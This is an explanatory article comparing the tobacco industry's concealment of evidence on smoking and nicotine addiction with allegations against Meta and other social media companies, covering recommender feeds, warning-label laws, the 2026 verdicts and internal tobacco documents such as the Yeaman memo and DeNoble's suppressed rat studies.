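# Tobacco industry suppression of health evidence as a precedent for harms from engagement-driven technology

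## What is being compared, and who made the comparison?

From the 1950s to the 1990s, the large American cigarette companies publicly disputed that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive, although their own scientists had largely accepted both. They paid for research that made the science seem unsettled and lobbied against regulation. Since the late 2010s, critics have likened Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok to cigarettes, and the platforms' owners to tobacco companies. Senators, a US Surgeon General and some employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have made the same comparison, and in 2026 lawyers presented a jury with arguments much like those in the tobacco lawsuits.

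### The two products

A burning cigarette gives off tiny droplets that carry nicotine deep into the lungs. The nicotine passes into the blood and reaches the brain within about ten to twenty seconds. There it binds to receptors for one of the brain's own signalling chemicals and triggers a release of dopamine, which helps train the brain to repeat whatever came just before. A regular smoker's brain has adapted to nicotine, so as the level falls over the next few hours, the smoker becomes irritable and craves nicotine until the next cigarette brings relief. Smokers' cancers come mostly from tar and other products of burning rather than from nicotine, so a nicotine patch can supply the drug without most of the danger.

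A social media feed holds its users by other means. A platform has far more posts and videos than anyone could look at, so it relies on a recommender system: software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will respond. In a typical design the software narrows a huge stock of items to a few hundred candidates. For each one it estimates, from the past behaviour of this user and of similar users, how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or watch to the end. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the highest totals first:

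score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(watches to the end) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.3. A provocative remark with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.45, so it appears above the photo. Whatever the user does next becomes data for the next prediction. Engagement is the general name for such measured activity, including time spent, clicks, likes, comments and return visits. The score doesn't measure whether the user is better off unless the company adds a term for that.

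Users get the feed for free, and advertisers pay for it, typically by bidding in an automated auction for a slot between two posts. More scrolling creates more slots to sell. It also yields data about what the user responds to, which makes each slot worth more. Any change that cuts the time people spend on these networks could therefore hurt profits, as Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) observes. A cigarette company also profits when customers cannot stop, but its money comes directly from the smoker.

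### The two histories

In December 1953, after experiments in which cigarette tar produced tumours on mice, the heads of the leading cigarette companies met in New York and planned a joint public relations campaign. It opened weeks later with a newspaper advertisement called the Frank Statement. In 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and Congress soon required a warning on every packet. In 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents were leaked that year, and states began to sue. Their suits brought out many more through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In 1998 the largest companies signed the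 Master Settlement Agreement, a contract with 46 states that committed them to annual payments and limits on marketing. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades.

The social media history is much shorter. In January 2018, prominent figures at the World Economic Forum in Davos called on governments to regulate Facebook. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to Congress and to *The Wall Street Journal*, which based its Facebook Files series on them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, liable for harm to a young user, and in August Meta agreed to pay US states up to $16.7 billion. In the tobacco case, Kessler ruled after a full trial on half a century of documents, whereas much of the case against Meta still consists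 of allegations in plaintiffs' briefs.

### Five claims in one phrase

People on both sides of the argument speak of social media's "Big Tobacco moment". The phrase bundles five claims:

1. The product is addictive.
2. It causes serious harm.
3. The company knew.
4. The company hid what it knew.
5. The remedies used on tobacco would work here.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false, so each needs its own evidence. This is easy to miss with cigarettes, because the first four claims proved true and smoking fell a long way after governments acted. Caffeine causes dependence, with withdrawal headaches, but does most adults no serious harm. Asbestos killed people, and some manufacturers concealed what they knew about it, but it was not addictive. Cigarettes were already causing cancer in the 1920s, before their makers had good evidence of it. They still cause disease, although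 the major cigarette companies have publicly conceded this since about 2000.

The third claim depends on the second, since nobody can know of a harm that does not exist. The fourth can be true even if both are false, because a company may suppress a study whose alarming result later turns out to be a mistake.

Hiding evidence also takes several forms, which require different proof. Much of the dispute over Meta concerns internal research, which a company runs or commissions for its own use and need not publish. Leaving such a study unpublished is ordinary business practice. It becomes suppression when the company stops, withholds, alters or hides research because the results would harm it, so an accuser has to show motive. In selective sharing, the company publicises only the genuine studies whose results suit it, and every sentence it publishes may be true. Manufactured doubt means making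 a well-supported finding look unsettled to delay regulation or liability. An accuser must show that the finding was well supported at the time, which is easier for the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1964 than for the link between social media and teenage depression in 2021.

### From Davos to the Senate

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, compared the products. He said at Davos that governments should regulate Facebook exactly as they had regulated cigarettes: "They're addictive, they're not good for you" (Bach, 2018, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Wants to Regulate Facebook Like Cigarettes*). His comparison does not depend on any secret research. The investor George Soros went further on intent that week, accusing Facebook and Google of "deliberately" engineering addiction. But he had a different remedy in mind, arguing that their near-monopoly over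 the distribution of information made the companies public utilities (Bach, 2018, *‘A Web of Totalitarian Control’*).

Some insiders of the period professed ignorance. Sean Parker, a former president of Facebook, said, "God only knows what it's doing to our children's brains," in a remark that resurfaced in Business Insider's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff*. The remark expresses alarm, but it does not fit well with the claim that the company knew.

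The Senate hearing of 5 October 2021 shifted attention from the product to the company's files. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired it, had sued the tobacco industry as attorney general of Connecticut. He used "big tobacco moment" to mean the point in that litigation when the states discovered that the companies knew their product caused cancer: "they had done the research, they concealed the files", according to Rev's transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*. Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, had told the senators a few days earlier that the company's leaked research was "not a bombshell".

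Haugen accused Facebook of "hooking kids" on an "addictive experience", as The Washington Times (2021) reported. She also cited tobacco, along with seat belts and opioids, as a precedent for government action. But she drew a contrast too. When cigarette companies advertised filters as safer, she said, outside scientists could test the claim and refute it. Nobody outside Facebook can do the same, because only the company can see how it personalises each feed. A laboratory can buy the same cigarettes as a smoker, but each feed is generated for one person at one moment. On this view, secrecy matters more for social media than it did for tobacco, so her main demand was full transparency. Haugen had worked on civic misinformation and counter-espionage at Facebook, so her testimony about teenagers' health is only as strong as the documents behind it.

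### The Surgeon General's warning label

In a June 2024 opinion piece for *The New York Times*, Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, asked Congress to apply a tobacco remedy to social media by requiring platforms to carry a warning label. The label would say that their use is "associated with significant mental health harms" in teenagers and remind families that social media "has not been proved safe". *Surgeon general asks Congress to require warning labels on social media* (Chapman, 2024) describes the rest of Murthy's plan, which also included independent safety audits, a duty on companies to share their data on health effects with outside scientists and the public, and legal limits on push notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll.

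The proposed wording is weaker than the 1964 committee's finding that smoking causes lung cancer. "Associated with" leaves open whether unhappy teenagers use social media more or become unhappy by using it, and "not been proved safe" shifts the burden of proof to the company, as regulators do with medicines. There are respectable reasons for that shift where children are concerned, but it is a different argument from the one for cigarette warnings. Murthy's evidence that labels "can increase awareness and change behavior" also came from tobacco studies, so it concerns warnings printed on a packet about an established danger.

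The next day, in *Social Media Isn’t Like Smoking. Warnings Won’t Work*, the columnist Dave Lee (2024) supported Murthy's broad conclusions about harm but expected warning labels to do little to change habits. He wanted more forceful action.

Federal legislation stalled, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* (2025), but Minnesota, Colorado, New York and California have passed laws requiring warning labels on social media. Zack Stephenson, the legislator behind Minnesota's law, argued that nobody should have expected tobacco companies in the 1950s to make cigarettes less addictive, because "Addiction was their business model." One of Minnesota's sample pop-ups, reproduced in MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning law* (2026), warns that endless scrolling and automatic video "may make it difficult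 to stop" and gives a crisis line number. New York's version, due on 1 January 2027, would fill the screen for ten seconds when a user under 18 first opens the app each day, and for thirty seconds after three hours of use.

NetChoice, a trade group that represents Meta, Google and Amazon among others, has sued over all four laws, arguing that they violate the First Amendment by forcing private companies to deliver the government's message. *New York Wants To Force Social Media Apps To Display Mental Health* (Pauze, 2026) explains that a state may compel disclosures in commercial speech if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial", but must meet a far stricter standard for other speech. NetChoice argues that a feed consists of other people's speech and is not a physical product, and that research on the harms is inconclusive.

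The argument has done well in court so far. A federal judge blocked Colorado's law in November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025), and Minnesota's was on hold on the day its labels were due to appear (Hoggard, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*, 2026). The challenge to California's law came in October 2026, and the suit against New York followed on 13 November (CNA, *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*, 2026). If courts apply the "factual and uncontroversial" test, the fifth claim depends on the second, because a compulsory warning is harder to defend when the evidence of harm is less settled.

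Rules on design may have better prospects than labels. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, a separate law, restricts personalised feeds for minors. TikTok, Meta and YouTube asked a federal court to suspend parts of the act, and the court refused. In the ruling, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Davila (2026) wrote that the state adopted the act partly in response to the Surgeon General's findings.

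### Meta's staff and the 2026 verdicts

Lawsuits against the platforms have since revealed comparisons that Meta's own employees made in private, the best known of which are to drugs. Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* reports that a senior researcher wrote "IG is a drug" of Instagram, and another employee replied, "LOL, I mean, all social media. We're basically pushers." The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) merges the two messages into one person's words, which loses the joking tone of the reply. It also includes a more serious passage, in which the researcher wrote that directives from the top "drive it all towards making sure people keep coming back for more". The messages are fair evidence that some staff thought Instagram was habit-forming and believed management wanted it to be, but they cannot establish whether heavy users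 are clinically addicted.

A different message mentions tobacco by name and is about concealment. In 2019 Meta planned a study with the research firm Nielsen that would ask some users to quit Facebook and Instagram for a month. It resembled a deactivation experiment, in which researchers compare randomly chosen people who stop using a platform with people who continue. In pilot tests, people who paused Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and the plaintiffs allege that Meta then stopped the project. One employee had asked whether, if the results were bad and Meta didn't publish them but they leaked, Meta would look like tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". McGraw Hill's *Lawsuit Alleges Social Media Giants Buried Their Own Research* (2026) includes the exchange and Meta's reply.

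The employee was worried about appearances and was describing something that had not yet happened. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the plaintiffs had mischaracterised the study and Meta's decision to end it. Researchers had been trying to design around "expectation effects", in which people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do. If Stone is right, the pilot is poor evidence of harm, but it would still be fair to ask whether Meta would have shelved an equally flawed study with a flattering result.

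By 2026 the comparison was mostly about legal exposure. The Los Angeles case was a bellwether trial, an early test case used to judge what a large group of similar cases is worth. The plaintiff's lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than users' posts, because Section 230, a US law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. "It's your own conduct, not somebody else's," the legal scholar Mary Anne Franks told The Markup, summarising the theory. The arguments echoed those of the 1990s tobacco suits, according to Scientific American's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent in landmark social media addiction case*, and Bloomberg saw a risk that the companies would be put in the same category as cigarette and opioid makers. Matthew Schettenhelm, an analyst quoted in the same article, was more cautious, saying that the lawyers had picked this case from thousands,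 so it was "probably an exceptionally strong case". Meta answered that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The verdict does not refute that claim about teenagers in general, but it shows that a jury could find the apps' design responsible for harm to one young woman.

The phrase "Big Tobacco moment" changed meaning again when Meta settled with the states in August. In *Meta settlement gives social media its Big Tobacco moment*, Bomey and Moore (2026) used it to mean a deal that would reshape an industry, though they noted that the sum was a small fraction of the more than $200 billion that states had collected under the 1998 tobacco agreement. Blumenthal had meant the exposure of hidden files, which a settlement doesn't require. Even a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own enforceable order, can require a company to pay and change its product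 without admitting that the product is addictive or harmful, or that anyone hid the evidence.

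## What did tobacco companies know, and how did they keep it from the public?

Lawsuits and leaks in the 1990s made millions of the cigarette companies' internal papers public, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now keeps them online. Anyone can compare what company staff wrote privately with what the companies told the public at the time. Company scientists mostly followed the published work of outside scientists on lung cancer, but some company staff recognized that nicotine was addictive 25 years before the Surgeon General did.

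### From Teague's survey to the Frank Statement

By the end of 1953, hospital studies had found far more heavy smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had then painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and produced tumours. The surgeon Alton Ochsner said in Time's *Medicine* pages that their work had "proven beyond any doubt" that tobacco tar contains something that causes cancer. Since 1933, the American death rate from lung cancer had quadrupled among men and doubled among women.

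In February of that year, before the mouse results appeared, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, surveyed the published research for the company. He concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The survey contained no secret findings, since Teague had run no experiments, but it shows that a company chemist read the literature much as the company's critics did. Company lawyers said the report should not circulate, according to Teague's account in the Los Angeles Times' *RJR Lawyers Quashed Research, Memo Says*.

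In December Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, gathered the heads of rival companies at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, whose founder, John Hill, advised them to fund research rather than flatly deny the harm. His staff wanted the word "research" in the name of the companies' joint committee to make its statements more credible. Liggett & Myers, the maker of Chesterfield, did not join.

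The result was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement of 4 January 1954. It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to the court papers quoted in *TIRC Announced*. The Statesman (1954) in Salem, Oregon, printed it on page 12. Fourteen companies and trade associations signed it, including growers and warehouse owners.

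The full text is in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*. The signatories called the results of the mouse experiments inconclusive, though they accepted that doctors "of professional standing" had done them. They then attributed several claims to unnamed "distinguished authorities": that lung cancer has many possible causes, that the authorities do not agree on which is to blame, that there is "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes", and that the statistics could equally well implicate many other aspects of modern life. In their own name they added, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."

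The companies also promised to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and to always cooperate closely with those who protect it. They said they would pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). A scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would run the research, advised by a board of scientists with no stake in the industry.

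Some of this was defensible in January 1954. Authorities disagreed, and tumours on a mouse's back do not prove that smoke causes cancer in a human lung. A British government panel had concluded two months earlier that the link was real and probably causal, but the government had not published the panel's report. The flat statement of belief is harder to defend. E. A. Darr, the president of R.J. Reynolds, signed it eleven months after Teague's survey. He may never have seen the survey, since the lawyers did not want it to circulate, and in that case he could have been sincere.

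### What company staff wrote, 1962 to 1980

By the early 1960s the private papers were much blunter. Alan Rodgman, who ran chemical research at R.J. Reynolds, wrote in a 1962 appraisal for the company that the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming. Some of that evidence came from the industry itself. SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem* lists TIRC studies that had isolated cancer-causing compounds in smoke, produced tumours with it, and shown that it paralyses the tiny hairs that clear the airways.

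The same year, scientists from British American Tobacco (BAT) and its American subsidiary, Brown & Williamson, met in Southampton, England. PBS reports that they planned a secret research programme with 6,000 mice and a new laboratory at Harrogate. They aimed either to disprove that smoking causes lung cancer or to find and remove the harmful parts of the smoke. The mood was optimistic, and the scientists seem to have wanted a safer cigarette. They were also frank about nicotine. PBS's *Act I, Scene 2* quotes Sir Charles Ellis, a physicist who advised BAT, telling the meeting that nicotine was "a very fine drug".

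The best-known document of the period is a memo that Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote on 17 July 1963 to prepare the company for the Surgeon General's report, then six months away. Having read BAT's research on nicotine and stress, Yeaman wrote, "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," and went on, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

Yeaman introduced the memo's list of diseases as what "we will assume the Surgeon General's committee to say", though the memo is often read as a confession about cancer as well as addiction. The notes in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* read it that way. Speaking for himself elsewhere in the memo, Yeaman hoped that research would clear cigarettes but thought the odds "greatly against success", and he expected some combination of substances in the smoke to turn out to promote cancer. He attached no such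 qualification to his sentence about addiction.

Yeaman wanted the companies to stop repeating "not proven", the stock phrase of the TIRC's scientific director, and to spend heavily on finding and removing whatever in smoke caused cancer. He also proposed a voluntary warning on the packet, partly for legal reasons. Smokers who sued had nearly always lost, because courts held that they had accepted a known risk, and he thought a warning would strengthen that defence. Without one, he worried, a jury might decide that the seller had "lulled" the buyer. The companies put no warning on packets until Congress required one, and they went on saying "not proven" for decades.

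Yeaman was well ahead of official science on addiction. In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee called smoking a habit rather than an addiction, and no Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive until 1988. Brown & Williamson was aware that ordinary smokers knew even less. SourceWatch's *Future Consumer Reaction to Nicotine* quotes a company employee who wrote in 1978 that "very few consumers are aware of the effects of nicotine", including its "addictive nature". This is hard to reconcile with the companies' standard courtroom argument that smokers had always known what they were doing.

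Tobacco companies had a legal reason not to admit that smoking was addictive. According to a 1980 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, the companies' law firm, Shook, Hardy & Bacon, had warned that addiction was "the most potent weapon" an opposing lawyer could have in a lung cancer case. A company could hardly tell a jury that a smoker had freely chosen to continue if it had admitted that the smoker was addicted (SourceWatch, *Untitled Tobacco Institute memo about addiction issue*). When the Surgeon General's report on nicotine addiction came out in 1988, the Institute said that it contradicted common sense.

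### Closing a laboratory

Staff at R.J. Reynolds' biological research division in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, exposed mice, rats and rabbits to cigarette smoke. In March 1970 the company abruptly disbanded the division, in what became known as the "mouse house massacre". Joseph Bumgarner, one of the scientists, later testified in a Texas lawsuit that the company ordered him and 25 colleagues to hand their notebooks to the legal department and then fired them. They had been studying emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue. Bumgarner said that lawyers and executives feared the findings would turn up in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says Reynolds Feared Test Results* (1996).

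Bumgarner was describing other people's motives 25 years later, but a memo from the time confirms that there was something to fear. In December 1969, L. Weissbecker of Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, reported a conversation with a Reynolds scientist at an industry meeting. Reynolds had exposed rats to the smoke of up to 500 cigarettes, and "emphysema was produced". Bergman and Zill reproduce the memo in *The Criminal Case Against the Tobacco Industry*. It does not show why the laboratory closed three months later. Companies close laboratories for ordinary reasons such as cost, but cost would not explain why the legal department wanted the notebooks.

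Weissbecker sent copies to two of Philip Morris's research chiefs, Helmut Wakeham and Thomas Osdene. Thirteen months later the company's chairman, Joseph Cullman, said on the television programme *Face the Nation* that he did not believe cigarettes were hazardous to health. One experiment on rats would not have proved him wrong, but viewers had no way to learn of this unwelcome result from a competitor, which his research chiefs already knew about.

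### Moving work abroad

Philip Morris did much of its own animal research in Germany. In 1971 it bought the Institut für Biologische Forschung (INBIFO), a contract laboratory in Cologne, through a Swiss subsidiary. According to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, the company was routinely testing smoke on cells and live rodents by the 1980s, and it refined the methods at INBIFO and at a second laboratory in Belgium.

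The case that Philip Morris used INBIFO, its laboratory in Cologne, to conceal research depends on what the company's research chiefs wrote. In 1970 Wakeham recommended buying INBIFO partly because the company could do work there that it was reluctant to do in the United States. In a handwritten note, Osdene arranged for documents to stay in Cologne and for important letters to go to his home, where he would act on them and destroy them. An American plaintiff could demand papers from an office in Virginia far more easily than from a Swiss subsidiary's laboratory in Germany. Owning a foreign laboratory is not secretive in itself, and Philip Morris did not always hide this one. By 1997 it had joined two toxicology societies to help its scientists present and publish INBIFO results.

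The company considered doing the same with some of its American research. In 1983 managers discussed moving a set of rat experiments from Richmond, Virginia, to the company's laboratory in Lausanne, or firing the scientists and rehiring them as outside contractors. The managers said the work was sensitive and they did not want anyone to misinterpret it "if it got out". Victor DeNoble, who ran the experiments, described these discussions under oath in the federal racketeering case, in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*.

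### Blocking publication

Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to help develop a substitute for nicotine that would act on the brain in the same way but put less strain on the heart. The programme was based on the premise that people smoke mainly for nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain, and DeNoble never heard anyone at the company seriously dispute this. Over four years his laboratory tested several hundred molecules, which required a reliable way to tell whether a rat found a substance rewarding.

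DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele ran a tube into a vein of each rat and put the animal in a chamber with two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other started a pump that sent a dose of nicotine into the vein. In earlier experiments elsewhere, researchers had also used food to get rats to press the lever, so nobody could be sure the animals were pressing it for nicotine alone. DeNoble and Mele avoided using food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen.

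The 18 rats pressed the nicotine lever more than the dummy lever, and more than they pressed for salt water. They pressed less when the pump delivered nicotine regardless of what they did. When the researchers reduced the dose, the rats at first pressed more often. When a dose required up to six presses instead of one, they still took about as many doses as before.

The most original step was to test where nicotine was having its effect. Rats stopped pressing a lever for nicotine when given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine in the brain, but kept pressing when given hexamethonium, which blocks it only in the rest of the body. They were therefore pressing the lever for nicotine's effect on the brain.

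DeNoble described nicotine as a "weak reinforcer", meaning that rats will not work as hard for it as for cocaine. This does not establish how addictive nicotine is in people, since alcohol is also a weak reinforcer in rats. Willingness to work for a drug is one of several warning signs of addiction, and DeNoble also wrote memos explaining to senior managers that animals may work for a drug without being addicted to it.

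Mele looked for another sign, tolerance. He injected rats with nicotine over several days while they worked for food. The drug disrupted their performance at first, but the effect faded, and it took higher doses to bring it back. The team also looked for withdrawal symptoms but found none, since the rats behaved as before when the nicotine was stopped. Philip Morris refused permission to publish the tolerance study. The withdrawal study was the only one it encouraged DeNoble to publish, and his manager, Jim Charles, described the result as "most important for PM and the industry". This is a clear case of selective sharing, because the company chose between two results from the same team.

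The team also found that acetaldehyde, another ingredient of smoke, strengthened nicotine's effect. Doses of the two chemicals that were too small to interest a rat separately became rewarding together. Executives in New York asked for the most rewarding ratio. Managers did not let the team publish the work, and for a time they referred to acetaldehyde only by a code name, E-44. DeNoble did not know whether Philip Morris ever used the finding in a cigarette.

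The lever experiments were nearly published. At a presentation in New York in late 1982, Ross Millhiser, one of the company's most senior executives, asked DeNoble why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". The company still let DeNoble submit his paper to the journal *Psychopharmacology* in January 1983, after a review that ended with the legal department, and the journal accepted it for September. Early in 1983 lawyers came to the laboratory and spent about six months copying its files. In July managers told DeNoble to withdraw the paper. He recalled being told that the work was sensitive and the timing wrong.

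That November Shep Pollack, whom DeNoble remembered as president of Philip Morris USA at the time, came to watch a rat press for nicotine. He asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive. A company lawyer, Fred Newman, told DeNoble not to answer. In January 1984 managers told the team to expand, but on 5 April Charles praised DeNoble's work and then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. The explanation was that the research conflicted with the industry's position in litigation. Given the January instruction, the decision to stop does not seem to have come from the scientific side. When DeNoble returned the next week to open a safe, the cages and the data were gone.

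DeNoble is our only source for the conversations, but documents support the main story. According to MUSC's online exhibition *1980 – 1999 Cigarette Marketers Try to Hold On*, counsel described the team's overall results as "extremely unfavorable" despite the absence of withdrawal symptoms, and advised the company to end its animal research on nicotine at once. After DeNoble left, the company refused him permission to publish. He and Mele went ahead in 1986, and a company lawyer sent DeNoble two letters, the second threatening "action". A paper on nicotine's sites of action in the brain had already gone to press, but he withdrew the lever paper again. Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling lists a similar letter to Mele among the racketeering acts.

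The story came out in March 1994, when Representative Henry Waxman released the paper. Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive and denied suppressing the research. The company had a point about addiction. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine* credits the researchers with the Surgeon General's 1988 conclusion that nicotine is addictive, but DeNoble claimed less than that for the lever experiments.

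Philip Morris's denial that it had suppressed the research was much weaker. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994), the company said that it had never sought an injunction, that almost every industry reviews its employees' papers, and that DeNoble had once bypassed the review. It didn't need an injunction, because DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement that never expired. The claim that he bypassed review can only refer to 1986, because in 1983 the paper had passed the company's review before managers stopped it. Herbert Barry, the journal's editor, confirmed that the company had forced the withdrawal. Philip Morris also pointed out, correctly, that DeNoble had published other nicotine research from his time there, but that doesn't explain why it made him withdraw this paper.

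Jack Henningfield of the National Institute on Drug Abuse told the Deseret News that the withdrawal had set the field back at least six years. He knew the work well because DeNoble, an old colleague, had sent him a draft. His estimate may be too high, since other laboratories had published at least three studies of rats working for nicotine, and *Science* had published one on squirrel monkeys in 1981. But other scientists lost a cleaner method and the evidence about the brain. *Psychopharmacology* finally published the paper in 2006.

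### Putting lawyers in charge

In discovery, a company can withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, and most material that it prepares for the lawsuit. These privileges let clients speak openly to their lawyers, but they do not cover a laboratory result just because a lawyer has read it. Cigarette companies tried to extend them to scientific work by having lawyers commission, direct or receive it, so that the companies could withhold research, such as a report on smoke and mice, as if it were legal advice.

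Lawyers at R.J. Reynolds influenced what scientists studied and how they wrote. One told scientists to put "alleged" before every mention of carcinogens, the Los Angeles Times reported. Rodgman, who had found the evidence overwhelming in 1962, recorded in a handwritten note that he had "destroyed reports and letters for legal reasons". At Brown & Williamson in 1985, company lawyer J. Kendrick Wells marked biological studies in the research files as "deadwood", including mouse experiments from the programme BAT had planned at Southampton. He wanted staff to remove and box the studies, and to make no notes about doing so.

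Philip Morris's outside lawyers reviewed DeNoble's work in a document marked for counsel only. They judged that one of his studies "serves to strengthen the adverse case" that smoking is an addiction, according to the extract in SourceWatch's *Attorney Work Product For Use of Counsel Only*. A company that expects lawsuits needs its lawyers to assess how its research will look in court, but letting their opinion decide which experiments continue goes beyond that role.

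DeNoble's managers also asked him to review outside reports on addiction as though he were a university scientist with no knowledge of the company's data. They wanted a public reply that used nothing from the Richmond laboratory. An ordinary reader would have assumed the reply reflected everything the company knew.

Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, call this kind of work covert science: research that lawyers controlled so that the companies could hide the findings. They distinguish it from the research that the industry paid for and publicised, through bodies such as the TIRC, to draw attention to other causes of disease. Courts can set aside attorney-client privilege when a client has used lawyers to further a fraud, and in 1998 a Minnesota court did so for tens of thousands of tobacco documents.

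### The 1994 hearing and the leaks

On 14 April 1994, two weeks after Waxman released DeNoble's paper, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies testified before his subcommittee. Representative Ron Wyden asked each of them whether nicotine was addictive. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds began to argue that cigarettes "clearly do not meet the classic definitions of addiction" because they do not intoxicate. Wyden took that as a no and moved on. The others answered briefly. Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, Yeaman's former company, said, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive," according to the extract in *Tobacco Under Oath* by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

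Because the men said "I believe," a prosecutor would have had to prove what each of them privately thought. The Justice Department investigated and charged none of them with perjury.

Johnston's answer was the industry's considered position. Philip Morris told a federal advisory committee the same year that a drug is addictive only if it causes intoxication, withdrawal and tolerance, as *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* explains. The argument had some scientific basis, since scientists had used such definitions earlier in the century. But the company was relying on the absence of intoxication, while its own unpublished study showed that nicotine produces tolerance in rats. The definition also suited the company, because cigarettes easily count as addictive under a modern one, which looks at whether people keep taking a drug when they want to stop.

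The executives also said that nicotine was in cigarettes for taste, but DeNoble could not recall any document about the company's nicotine research that mentioned taste. Philip Morris papers in the Congressional Record (1995) describe a plan to lower the tar in a Marlboro in steps, add nicotine, and test the results on 150 volunteers. The plan shows that the company was interested in adjusting nicotine, but taste may well have been part of the reason, since the volunteers were to say how acceptable they found each cigarette.

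When the racketeering case came to trial a decade later, the companies argued that their public statements had been opinions held in good faith. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that this was factually false, on both disease and addiction. The companies also called an expert, Peter Rowell. *Joint Defendants' Written Direct Examination of Peter P. Rowell, Ph.D* has a section comparing their internal documents with the outside science of the day. The comparison is fair to raise, because a company cannot hide what everybody already knows. On lung cancer, Teague and Rodgman had relied largely on published work. But if the evidence was public and the companies' own scientists found it convincing, it is harder to believe that the denials were sincere.

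Most of this was still secret when the executives testified. Merrell Williams, who had worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, had taken copies of confidential papers, including Yeaman's memo. According to Frontline, the papers reached Congress through Dick Scruggs, a Mississippi lawyer, and Mike Moore, the state's attorney general. *The New York Times* reported on them in May 1994, three weeks after the hearing. That month, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, also received a box of the papers at his office from a sender who gave the name "Mr. Butts", after a cartoon cigarette. Brown & Williamson said the papers were stolen and went to court but failed to get them back.

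Glantz and his colleagues published their analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in July 1995. One paper, *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995), follows what employees of Brown & Williamson and BAT wrote about nicotine from 1962 to 1984. Another, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, describes a legal and public relations strategy to avoid liability for the diseases that smoking causes. In October 1999, after the states' lawsuits had brought out millions more pages, Philip Morris said publicly that smoking is addictive.

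## How did industry-funded science create doubt about smoking?

The companies promised research in the Frank Statement, and they did pay for it. From 1954 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee gave grants to scientists at universities and hospitals, most of whom published their results under their own names. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and lasted until the 1998 settlement ordered its dissolution (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*). Much of the work was sound, and the Council helped the companies mislead people with results that were public and true, whereas Philip Morris had to hide DeNoble's rat experiments.

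### Who chose the Council's projects

In 1954 the committee appointed C. C. Little, a prominent geneticist, as scientific director. Little had once run the organisation that became the American Cancer Society, so he was hard to dismiss as a stooge. He had long believed that heredity largely decides who gets cancer. A board of outside scientists judged grant applications. The administrator, W. T. Hoyt, came from the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton.

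The board spent most of the money on the general biology of disease and comparatively little on what cigarette smoke does to smokers. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reports that as evidence against cigarettes grew, the industry paid for research on other possible causes of cancer, including hormones and "nervous tension". The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose research showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this method "industrial distraction" in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* and think technology companies have since adopted it in the research they fund.

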